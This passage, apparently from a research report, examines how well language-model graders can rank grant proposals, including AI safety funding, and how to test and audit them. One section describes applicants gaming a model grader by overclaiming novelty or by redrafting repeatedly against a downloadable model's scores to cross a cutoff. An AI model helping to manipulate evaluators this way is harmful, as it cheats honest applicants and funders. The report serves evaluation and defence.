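Suppose that 25 of 500 submissions have a fatal flaw in the main text. Their summaries are no better or worse than the others', but experts find the flaws and rank these submissions last. A grader that used only the summaries, and otherwise ranked the submissions as the experts did, would still have a rho of about 0.90, but about five of its top 100 submissions would have a fatal flaw.

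At triage, this blind spot would do little harm. Reviewers could still reject the flawed submissions that got through, and a funder that removed the grader's bottom fifth would lose nothing fundable. The risk is much greater if the grader breaks ties after the experts have finished, because the winner may get no further review.

Planting faults in proposals cannot show whether a model wrongly rejects sound projects, for example because their summaries are plain. To test for that, researchers would have to make a proposal's summary worse, leave the project itself unchanged and measure how far the score fell.

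### Errors that models share

Using several models is less of a safeguard if they make the same mistakes. In the Swedish study, the models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another and at 0.22 with the experts'. If the models shared only information about what experts value, their scores would correlate at only about 0.08. (This is 0.22 squared, divided by the correlation of 0.62 between panels. Using 0.32, the lower end of the confidence interval for the panel correlation, gives 0.15.) Most of the agreement between models must come from something else, such as a shared bias toward certain topics or phrases. Some of it could reflect real quality that the experts missed, though the data cannot show that.

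These shared preferences limit the gain from averaging models. By the formula used earlier for averaging reviewers, the mean of six such models would correlate with expert scores at about 0.33, no better than the best single model did. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the correlation above 0.38. If the models' errors were independent, the mean of six would correlate at about 0.46.

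Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors directly by having models choose the better of two chatbot responses. They used five small open-weight models with two prompts each, making ten judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

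The ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Using models from different companies may not help much, though. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Adding small, much weaker models to the leading ones made the errors more independent but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote to 91.5%, from 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

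*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern beyond chatbots and grants. It compared two kinds of model that mark work against a list of criteria, and the models agreed with one another more than with human markers.

Pooling works better for finding faults, as Litvak's rise from 71 to 93 shows, because only one system has to detect each fault. A funder could reasonably give reviewers a combined list of possible problems, although the list would also include each system's false alarms. La Caixa's rule that all three models must agree protects applicants from one model's quirks, but not from a bias that all three learned from the same past scores.

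### Age, country, length and field

In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) looked for systematic differences in the scores that ChatGPT 4o-mini gave to 117,650 journal articles in 26 fields. The model saw only titles and abstracts. In every field, articles from 2023 had a higher average score than those from 2003. Articles with longer abstracts also tended to score higher in every field, and the relationship was significant in 23. Articles with a Canadian first author scored higher in every field. Most other countries that publish heavily also had an advantage, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over the rest.

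Year, country and length together explained an average of 12% of the variation in scores within a field, which Thelwall and Kurt consider modest. In the British grant study, where rho was 0.26, the model's ranking shared only about 7% of its variance with the experts' ranking. The two studies used different models and documents, but influences of this size could matter as much as the agreement with experts that a funder hopes to use.

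The study had no expert scores for comparison, so it cannot show whether the differences are biases. Better journals may allow longer abstracts, and countries that spend more on research may produce better articles. The effect of age matters little within a single call, where all submissions are equally new, but it could mislead a funder that sets its cutoff from earlier years' scores. Thelwall and Kurt also found large differences between fields, with biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics at the top and veterinary science near the bottom. They recommend adjusting the scores for field and year.

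Experiments that change only the author's details provide stronger evidence of bias. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites one in which identical papers were more likely to be rejected when they listed a less prestigious affiliation, and others in which models favored well-known authors. A funder can remove names and institutions before grading, but applicants often describe their own earlier work in the text, which can identify them. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites evidence of a bias that would be harder to remove, in which model reviewers penalize authors who disclose limitations. In a grant competition, this would reward applicants for hiding the risks in their plans.

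### Applicants who write with AI

AI also changes the submissions. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH, along with about 131,000 public awards. They estimated AI use by comparing the words in each abstract with those in 2021 abstracts and in versions of the 2021 abstracts that a model had rewritten. AI use rose sharply from 2023.

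The researchers then measured each abstract's distinctiveness, or how far it was in meaning from projects the same agency had funded a year earlier. Abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI use were less distinctive than those at the 25th, by about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. This difference was probably not just stylistic, since having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness.

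At the NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher, but at the NSF there was no significant relationship. Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's proposals with that researcher's others, so the result doesn't simply reflect better applicants using more AI. But researchers may use AI more for safer projects, and the study cannot show that AI caused either effect.

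The correlations from the grant studies may not hold for proposals written with AI. The Swedish applications date from 1994 and the British ones from 2023, when AI use in American proposals had only begun to rise. If proposals become more alike, a grader will have smaller differences to judge. Funders also can't easily tell which proposals were written with AI, because applicants don't always have to say how they used it. The NSF encourages disclosure but does not require it, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

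A grader may even prefer text that a model wrote. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored model-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. The researchers took the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the model-written paper and had people with graduate training in computer science compare them without knowing who wrote what. The annotators chose the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the model-written one in 10, a difference that could be chance. Choosing the most extreme pairs also makes the annotators more likely to disagree with the model reviewers, so the check shows that the model reviewers can be wrong about such papers but not how often. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites other experiments in which models preferred model-written text.

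Applicants could go further and write for a particular grader. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* describes research in which AI ratings rose when abstracts emphasized novelty or overclaimed. It also describes researchers repeatedly paraphrasing abstracts, using a model's review scores as feedback. Anyone can download Gemma 3 27B, and UKRI publishes its assessment criteria, so an applicant could build a grader close to the one in the British study and redraft a proposal until its score rose.

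The model's scores are so close together that a small gain would be enough to lift a submission over a cutoff. In the engineering call, their standard deviation was 0.29, so a rewrite that added 0.15 points would move a submission from the 33rd percentile to about the 53rd, well above a cutoff that removed the bottom third. If only some applicants rewrote their submissions this way, they would push others below the cutoff without improving their own research.

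### Human reviewers use surface cues too

Human reviewers have many of the same weaknesses. For example, reviewers in the Swedish competition were biased against women. Qian and colleagues cite earlier work linking promotional language in grant proposals to funding, and NIH reviewers may have been more receptive to AI-assisted proposals.

Reviewers who stop trusting polished prose may turn to cues that are no fairer. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect panels to rely more on preliminary data and past delivery, which partly reflect who was funded before. They cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants who scored just above and just below a funding line. Over the next eight years, those above the line won more than twice as much further funding as those below it, and the researchers did not find that achievements from the first grant explained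 the gap.

A funder needs to know whether a grader is more biased, or misses more flaws, than the reviewers it would replace, and there is little evidence on this. Neither Thorne and colleagues nor Litvak measured how many of the planted faults human reviewers would have caught. A busy reviewer might also miss a bad timetable or an unreported exclusion. If human reviewers caught 20% of the faults that Thorne and colleagues planted, the model's 21% would be respectable, but if they caught 60%, it would be a strong reason not to replace a reviewer with the model.

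## Testing a grader on AI safety submissions

Funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, have good reason to want help with reviewing, because a few people read hundreds of applications, often within weeks. But no published work appears to compare a model grader's scores with expert scores on AI safety submissions, so a fund that wanted to use a grader would have to run its own test.

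### Who assesses the submissions

Most AI safety funding does not go through an open competition. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, only six of which take general applications. By the bulletin's rough estimates, those six will give about $142 million in 2026, less than a tenth of the total, and have the equivalent of 18 full-time staff working on AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest of the 13, gave about $409 million in 2025 and usually finds grantees through its own research.

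Part-time evaluators do much of the judging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had 12 of them for its main round in 2026. For triage, it also has about 40 people with budgets for quick "speculation grants". Any one of them can approve a grant, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026, has 15 evaluators and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Manifund, a funding platform that also publishes the bulletin, relies partly on "regrantors", who each decide alone how to spend a budget.

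BlueDot Impact, a training organization, makes much smaller grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and it took five days on average to decide.

The most useful example for testing a grader is the first round on grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, three reviewers aimed to award grants of $5,000 to $50,000 within a month of the launch. The round received 581 applications, so a reviewer would have had to read about 20 a day to finish them all in that time. Manifund reports that the organizers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared the $1 million.

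### Tools proposed or in use

Coefficient Giving already uses an automatic filter in one program, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations. According to Manifund, the filter removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that appear to be AI-generated. Relevance is fairly easy to judge. Rejecting submissions that appear AI-generated is riskier, because a founder who used a model to improve their English might still have an excellent plan.

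Manifund's Manival is the closest thing to a model grader for AI safety proposals. The user chooses criteria, such as the expertise of the project's leaders. For each criterion, a search model looks for evidence online and returns a score with its reasoning. Claude Opus then combines the results into an overall evaluation on a scale from 0 to 10. The grade therefore depends on online information about the applicant as well as on the proposal itself.

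Manival's developers expected it to be most useful for flagging promising projects, and did not want people to defer to it. One user's experience suggests they were right. The user looked up an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. Manival had deducted points for a lack of information about the team's background, although it had plenty. If the tool is only used to recommend projects, a mistake like this means one missed recommendation, but if it is used for triage, the applicant could lose a grant.

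In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the team also hopes to eventually use an AI model to triage incoming applications and find projects that match a funder's priorities.

The closest published evidence is a pilot that was not specifically about AI safety. *Grant Proposal*, a funding application to benchmark AI research evaluation, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro rated 55 papers that at least two people had evaluated. Its ratings correlated with the human ratings at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion. The applicants call these results preliminary. With 55 papers, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.68.

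### What a close decision involves

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, mostly for AI safety, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. To show donors what extra money would buy, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalized examples of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which were which. Five of them were:

| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Weekend research on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs | $6,000 |
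| Finishing a book on international law and AI governance | $25,000 |
| A year of building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia | $50,000 |
| A benchmark for goal-directed behavior in language models | $65,000 |
| Three years of doctoral research on making AI systems predictable | $175,000 |

All nine descriptions list achievements, such as papers in major journals, advice to governments, or a student group that grew tenfold. A grader that rewards a good track record would therefore have difficulty separating them.

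A project's price matters as much as its quality. The fund could have paid for 29 projects like the weekend one for the cost of the doctoral project. A quality score from 1 to 6 leaves out price, so a funder would need the grader and the experts to judge value for money instead.

The decision also depends on what would happen without the grant. The weekend researcher has a full-time job, and other funders had already paid for parts of the book. Even with this information, choosing between a benchmark and a community group requires an opinion about what the field lacks. Two well-informed grantmakers could disagree about that without either misreading a proposal.

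### What does not carry over from general research funding

The British grant study compared proposals within large calls that had a common form and criteria. AI safety funders work differently in several ways that affect how a grader can be tested.

The standard for funding can change abruptly. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025. SFF expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round of 2026 but recommended $63 million. A cutoff that matched one year's decisions could be far too strict or too lenient the next year, even if the model and the proposals stayed the same.

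Many of these funds also take applications on a rolling basis, so they need a fixed cutoff score, which can drift, as explained earlier. The application text can change too. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says applicants can edit an application at any time after submitting it, so the fund would have to store the version that the model scored.

AI safety experts sometimes disagree about whether a project would help or do harm. In 2026, SFF's organizers asked nine outside organizations for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants where this was in dispute. The organizations could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. If half had thought a project very good and half had thought it dangerous, an average score would have made it look mediocre.

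Averages are also the wrong target when one person can approve a grant. Suppose three regrantors score one project 9, 3 and 3 out of 10 and another 6, 6 and 6, and each funds anything they score at 8 or higher. The first project is funded and the second isn't, despite its higher mean. A model that reproduced the mean scores perfectly would rank the two in the wrong order. A test for this kind of fund has to count a submission as fundable if at least one regrantor would choose it.

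The pool of reviewers is small, and its members know the applicants. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes how four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 in late 2023 to the team that became Timaeus, a research organization. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the team's leader, so some of the relevant information was probably not in the proposal. Two of the others, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, later became two of the three reviewers for grantmaking.ai. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Even if a grader did well in tests at three of these funders, some of the same people might have judged some of the same projects each time.

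Applicants also have strong reasons to promote themselves. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* warns that few reliable signs distinguish good grants from bad ones, and that even fewer are hard to game. The earlier warning about applicants who write for a grader therefore applies here too.

### A test for triage

A fund should test a grader separately for each role. Triage needs the strictest test, because it is the only role in which a submission can be rejected without anyone having read it properly.

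Before running the model, the fund should write down the exact model and prompt, the share of submissions it plans to reject, and the largest loss it would accept. That loss depends on the cost of reviews and the harm from wrong rejections, as in the rule described earlier. Choosing the settings after seeing the results is especially tempting with Manival, because users can generate a new set of criteria at any time.

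The test needs past submissions from the whole range of quality, including those rejected after a quick look. If these quick rejections have no expert scores, reviewers will have to score at least a random sample of them.

Past funding decisions are a poor substitute for these scores. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants program, which is not limited to AI safety, funded 42 of 654 applications. It adds that many rejected applicants had great ideas but were turned down for unrelated reasons, such as conflicts of interest, a lack of money, or too little time to evaluate the idea in depth. If a fund counted only the 42 as fundable, its test would not count a grader's rejections of those other great ideas as errors. For grantmaking.ai, the 91 endorsed applications would be a better standard than the 33 that received money.

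The model should get each submission as it stood when the reviewers judged it. A tool that searches the web, as Manival does, should use only pages from before the decision. The model may still have learned in training how the project turned out, though this is less likely for recent submissions.

The experts should score without seeing the model's scores or one another's. The grantmaking.ai team considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for the first round. A commenter had warned that reviewers might anchor on early comments and recognizable names. Anchoring would make their scores agree more than independent scores would, so a single reviewer would look like a better judge than they are.

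The fund should report recall as the main result, with a confidence interval. It should also report wrong rejections separately for each research agenda and for groups such as first-time applicants, who may have little online for a tool like Manival to find. It also needs a human benchmark, with a person doing the same triage on the same submissions.

Researchers could already try something close to this, since the applications to grantmaking.ai are mostly public. The organizers screened out 143 of the 581 applications. If a grader rejected the same number and was as accurate as the model in the British study, it would reject about 12 of the 91 endorsed applications under the joint-normal model used earlier. A lottery would reject 22 on average, and a single reviewer as reliable as UKRI's would reject about nine.

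A loss of 12 out of 91 is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 22%. That would be enough to conclude that the grader was better than a lottery, which would lose 25%, but not to tell whether it was worse than the human reviewer. A fund that had decided in advance to accept a loss of no more than 5% would reject the grader, since the whole interval is above 5%.

The same design would work for a fellowship or a research hackathon. Applicants who deserve a place, or projects that deserve a prize, would replace the fundable submissions.

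### How many submissions the test needs

A single round is often too small to test a grader reliably. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept human correction, had just over 100 applicants in its first round. Suppose a grader had a rho of 0.26, the value Thelwall and colleagues found, in a round of 100. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.43. If a fifth of the submissions were fundable and the fund rejected the bottom half, it could lose anywhere from about 25% to 46% of the fundable submissions. A loss of 25% would be slightly better than a single British reviewer's, and 46% would be barely better than a lottery's.

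Counting the lost submissions directly avoids the joint-normal assumption, but the count depends on the number of fundable submissions, which is much smaller than the number of applicants. If a grader misses none of n fundable submissions, the highest true loss that is still reasonably consistent with the result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With a higher true loss than this, a test would miss none less than 5% of the time.

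| Fundable submissions in the test | Highest consistent loss if none is missed |
|---|---|
| 8 (grants in the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round) | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 33 (funded through grantmaking.ai) | 9% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 91 (endorsed on grantmaking.ai) | 3% |

A grader that loses none of the 20 fundable submissions in a round of 100 could therefore still have a true loss rate of one in seven. To lower that limit to 5%, a fund needs to test the grader on about 60 fundable submissions and find no losses. Collecting that many would take about 380 applications at grantmaking.ai's endorsement rate, or nearly 1,060 at its funding rate.

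A grader with a true loss of 2% would miss none of 60 fundable submissions only about 30% of the time, so a test of this size that allows no misses would usually fail a grader that the fund ought to accept. The fund can allow one or two misses if it tests more submissions. To show that the loss is below 5%, it needs 93 fundable submissions if the grader misses one, and 124 if it misses two.

Testing a grader on each research agenda separately requires even more fundable submissions. If 60 were spread evenly over four agendas, each agenda would have 15. A grader that missed none of the 15 in AI governance could still have a true miss rate of 18% on that agenda.

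Small tests are better at ruling graders out. In the round of 100, a lottery that rejected 20 submissions would lose four of the 20 fundable ones on average. If a grader also lost four, the fund would have little reason to continue. If the grader lost none, the fund could be fairly sure that it was better than a lottery, because a lottery would lose none in fewer than one round in 100.

A fund can get a larger sample by combining several years, as Stanford Impact Labs did with its four earlier rounds. It should apply the cutoff within each round so that changes in the funding standard don't distort the result. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants in its nine years, which would be enough to test a grader on several research agendas separately. Such a test would also need the fund's rejected applications, which are not in its public database, and permission to use them. Funds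 that pool their data should remove duplicates, since many applicants apply to several funds.

### Methods from AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a similar problem when it uses models to grade other models' answers. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* proposes using a Bayesian generalized linear model to answer the original research question and check the grader in the same analysis. This statistical model predicts each score from a weighted sum of factors, which can include whether a person or an LLM gave the score. A link function converts the sum to the graders' scale, such as pass or fail, or a number from 1 to 10. The analysis gives a range of possible values for each weight, with their probabilities, which shows how much uncertainty remains when there is little data.

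A fund could adapt this to look for a bias against one research agenda. In a simple version, with the scale left aside,

predicted score = quality of the submission + generosity of the grader + a × (1 if a model graded a governance submission, otherwise 0)

Each human reviewer has their own value for generosity, and so does the model. The weight a measures how differently the model scores governance submissions, after accounting for its general generosity and any difference in quality that the human reviewers also see. If a is almost certainly negative, the model marks governance submissions down compared with the reviewers. Either the model or the reviewers could be biased, and the analysis can't show which.

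This approach suits funds with small rounds or rolling intake, because each analysis can build on the results of the previous one. The funds would have to start over, or at least widen the ranges, whenever the model, the prompt or the application form changed.

To estimate recall from this analysis, the fund would have to take many plausible sets of weights, simulate the scores for each, apply the cutoff and count the fundable submissions lost. The resulting range depends on the statistical model being right. If the grader is accurate on ordinary work but erratic on ambitious work, a simple model would miss the difference. The direct count should therefore remain the main result, and the fund should use the statistical model to look for biases that the count is too small to reveal.

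To account for disagreement among its reviewers, a fund can report the grader's wrong rejections separately for submissions on which they agreed and those on which they split. If 40 of 60 fundable submissions had unanimous support and the other 20 divided the reviewers, the fund would report how many of the 40 and how many of the 20 the grader rejected.

| | Lost with unanimous support | Lost with divided reviewers | Total loss |
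|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 1 of 40 | 8 of 20 | 15% |
| Grader B | 6 of 40 | 3 of 20 | 15% |

Grader B rejects submissions that every reviewer wanted, so disagreement among experts can't explain those rejections. Grader A rarely does this, but it rejects two-fifths of the projects that reviewers disagreed about. A fund that wants to support unusual ideas might consider that worse.

It also helps to let reviewers say that a submission could reasonably go either way. If they can only answer yes or no, the test penalizes the model as much for contradicting a reviewer who was torn as for contradicting one who was certain. With the third option, the fund can calculate recall on the submissions that reviewers clearly wanted and treat the borderline ones as a separate group. SFF's option to abstain could serve the same purpose.

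### Auditing rejections after launch

Rejected submissions get no expert scores after launch, so recall calculated from the fund's own records would always be 100%.

The fund therefore has to review a random sample of the rejections anyway. Suppose it rejects 200 submissions, audits 40 of them, and finds that two are fundable. The best estimate is that 10 of the 200 rejections (5%) were mistakes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34, or from 2 to 31 after adjusting for the audit having covered a fifth of the rejections. If full review found 60 fundable submissions among those that passed triage, the narrower interval means the wrong-rejection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 34%.

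An audit of 40 that found no mistakes would be more reassuring, but the 200 rejections could still include about a dozen fundable submissions. The estimate becomes useful after several rounds. If the fund repeated the audit five times and found 10 mistakes in 200 audited submissions, the interval would be 2.4% to 9%, or about 5 to 18 mistakes for every 200 rejections. The fund can combine results from different rounds only if the grader and the cutoff stay the same.

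In this example, the audit uses a fifth of the reviews that triage was supposed to save. A fund with very few reviewers may be reluctant to spend their time on submissions that will mostly be weak. But without the audit, it can't know how many good submissions the triage rejects, and it would do better to reject fewer submissions.

Auditors should not know which submissions the model rejected, because la Caixa's reviewers found it hard to read flagged proposals neutrally. The fund can mix the 40 submissions into the ordinary queue and should fund any that reviewers would have chosen.

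The fund can also use the audited submissions to test a new version of the model. Each of the 40 stands for five rejections, so the fund should count each one five times when it estimates recall. Leaving the rejections out would favor the old version, because its mistaken rejections would be missing from the data.

### Testing the other roles

Flagging overlooked projects is the safest role to begin with, and the one Manival's developers had in mind. To test it, a fund could take submissions that its reviewers had turned down with similar scores, choose 30 that the model rates highly and 30 at random from the rest, and give all 60 to new reviewers who don't know which are which. The test measures how many more of the flagged submissions than of the others these reviewers want to fund. If they want to fund six flagged submissions and two of the others, the flags might be working, but a difference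 at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time if the flags were no better than random selection. The fund would still have found eight projects it had overlooked, so the test can be worthwhile even if it doesn't settle whether the flags work.

If a fund wants a model to replace one of several reviewers, it can test the model on old submissions that had at least four reviewers. The fund sets aside some of the reviews as the standard for judging its decisions. It makes those decisions using the remaining reviews, then makes them again with the model's review in place of one person's. The fund should count both the projects that change from accepted to rejected and those that change from rejected to accepted, because replacing a harsh reviewer with a generous model might lose no good projects but let through many more weak ones. The test doesn't apply to funds that rely on a single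 regrantor, because they don't have several reviewers.

Tie-breaking is the hardest role to test. The held-out-reviewer test described earlier would need hundreds of submissions with near-equal scores, and few AI safety funds have that many with several independent scores each. The Long-Term Future Fund's borderline cases suggest that such submissions would also differ in cost and purpose, so a small average advantage might be weak evidence about the next decision. These funds can better settle a close case by asking the applicant a question, offering part of the money, or asking another person to read the proposal. In its first round, grantmaking.ai set aside $100,000 of its budget to be given away by the people who wrote the best comments on applications. This is a cheap way to find new reviewers, and their judgements could also serve as the human benchmark in later tests.
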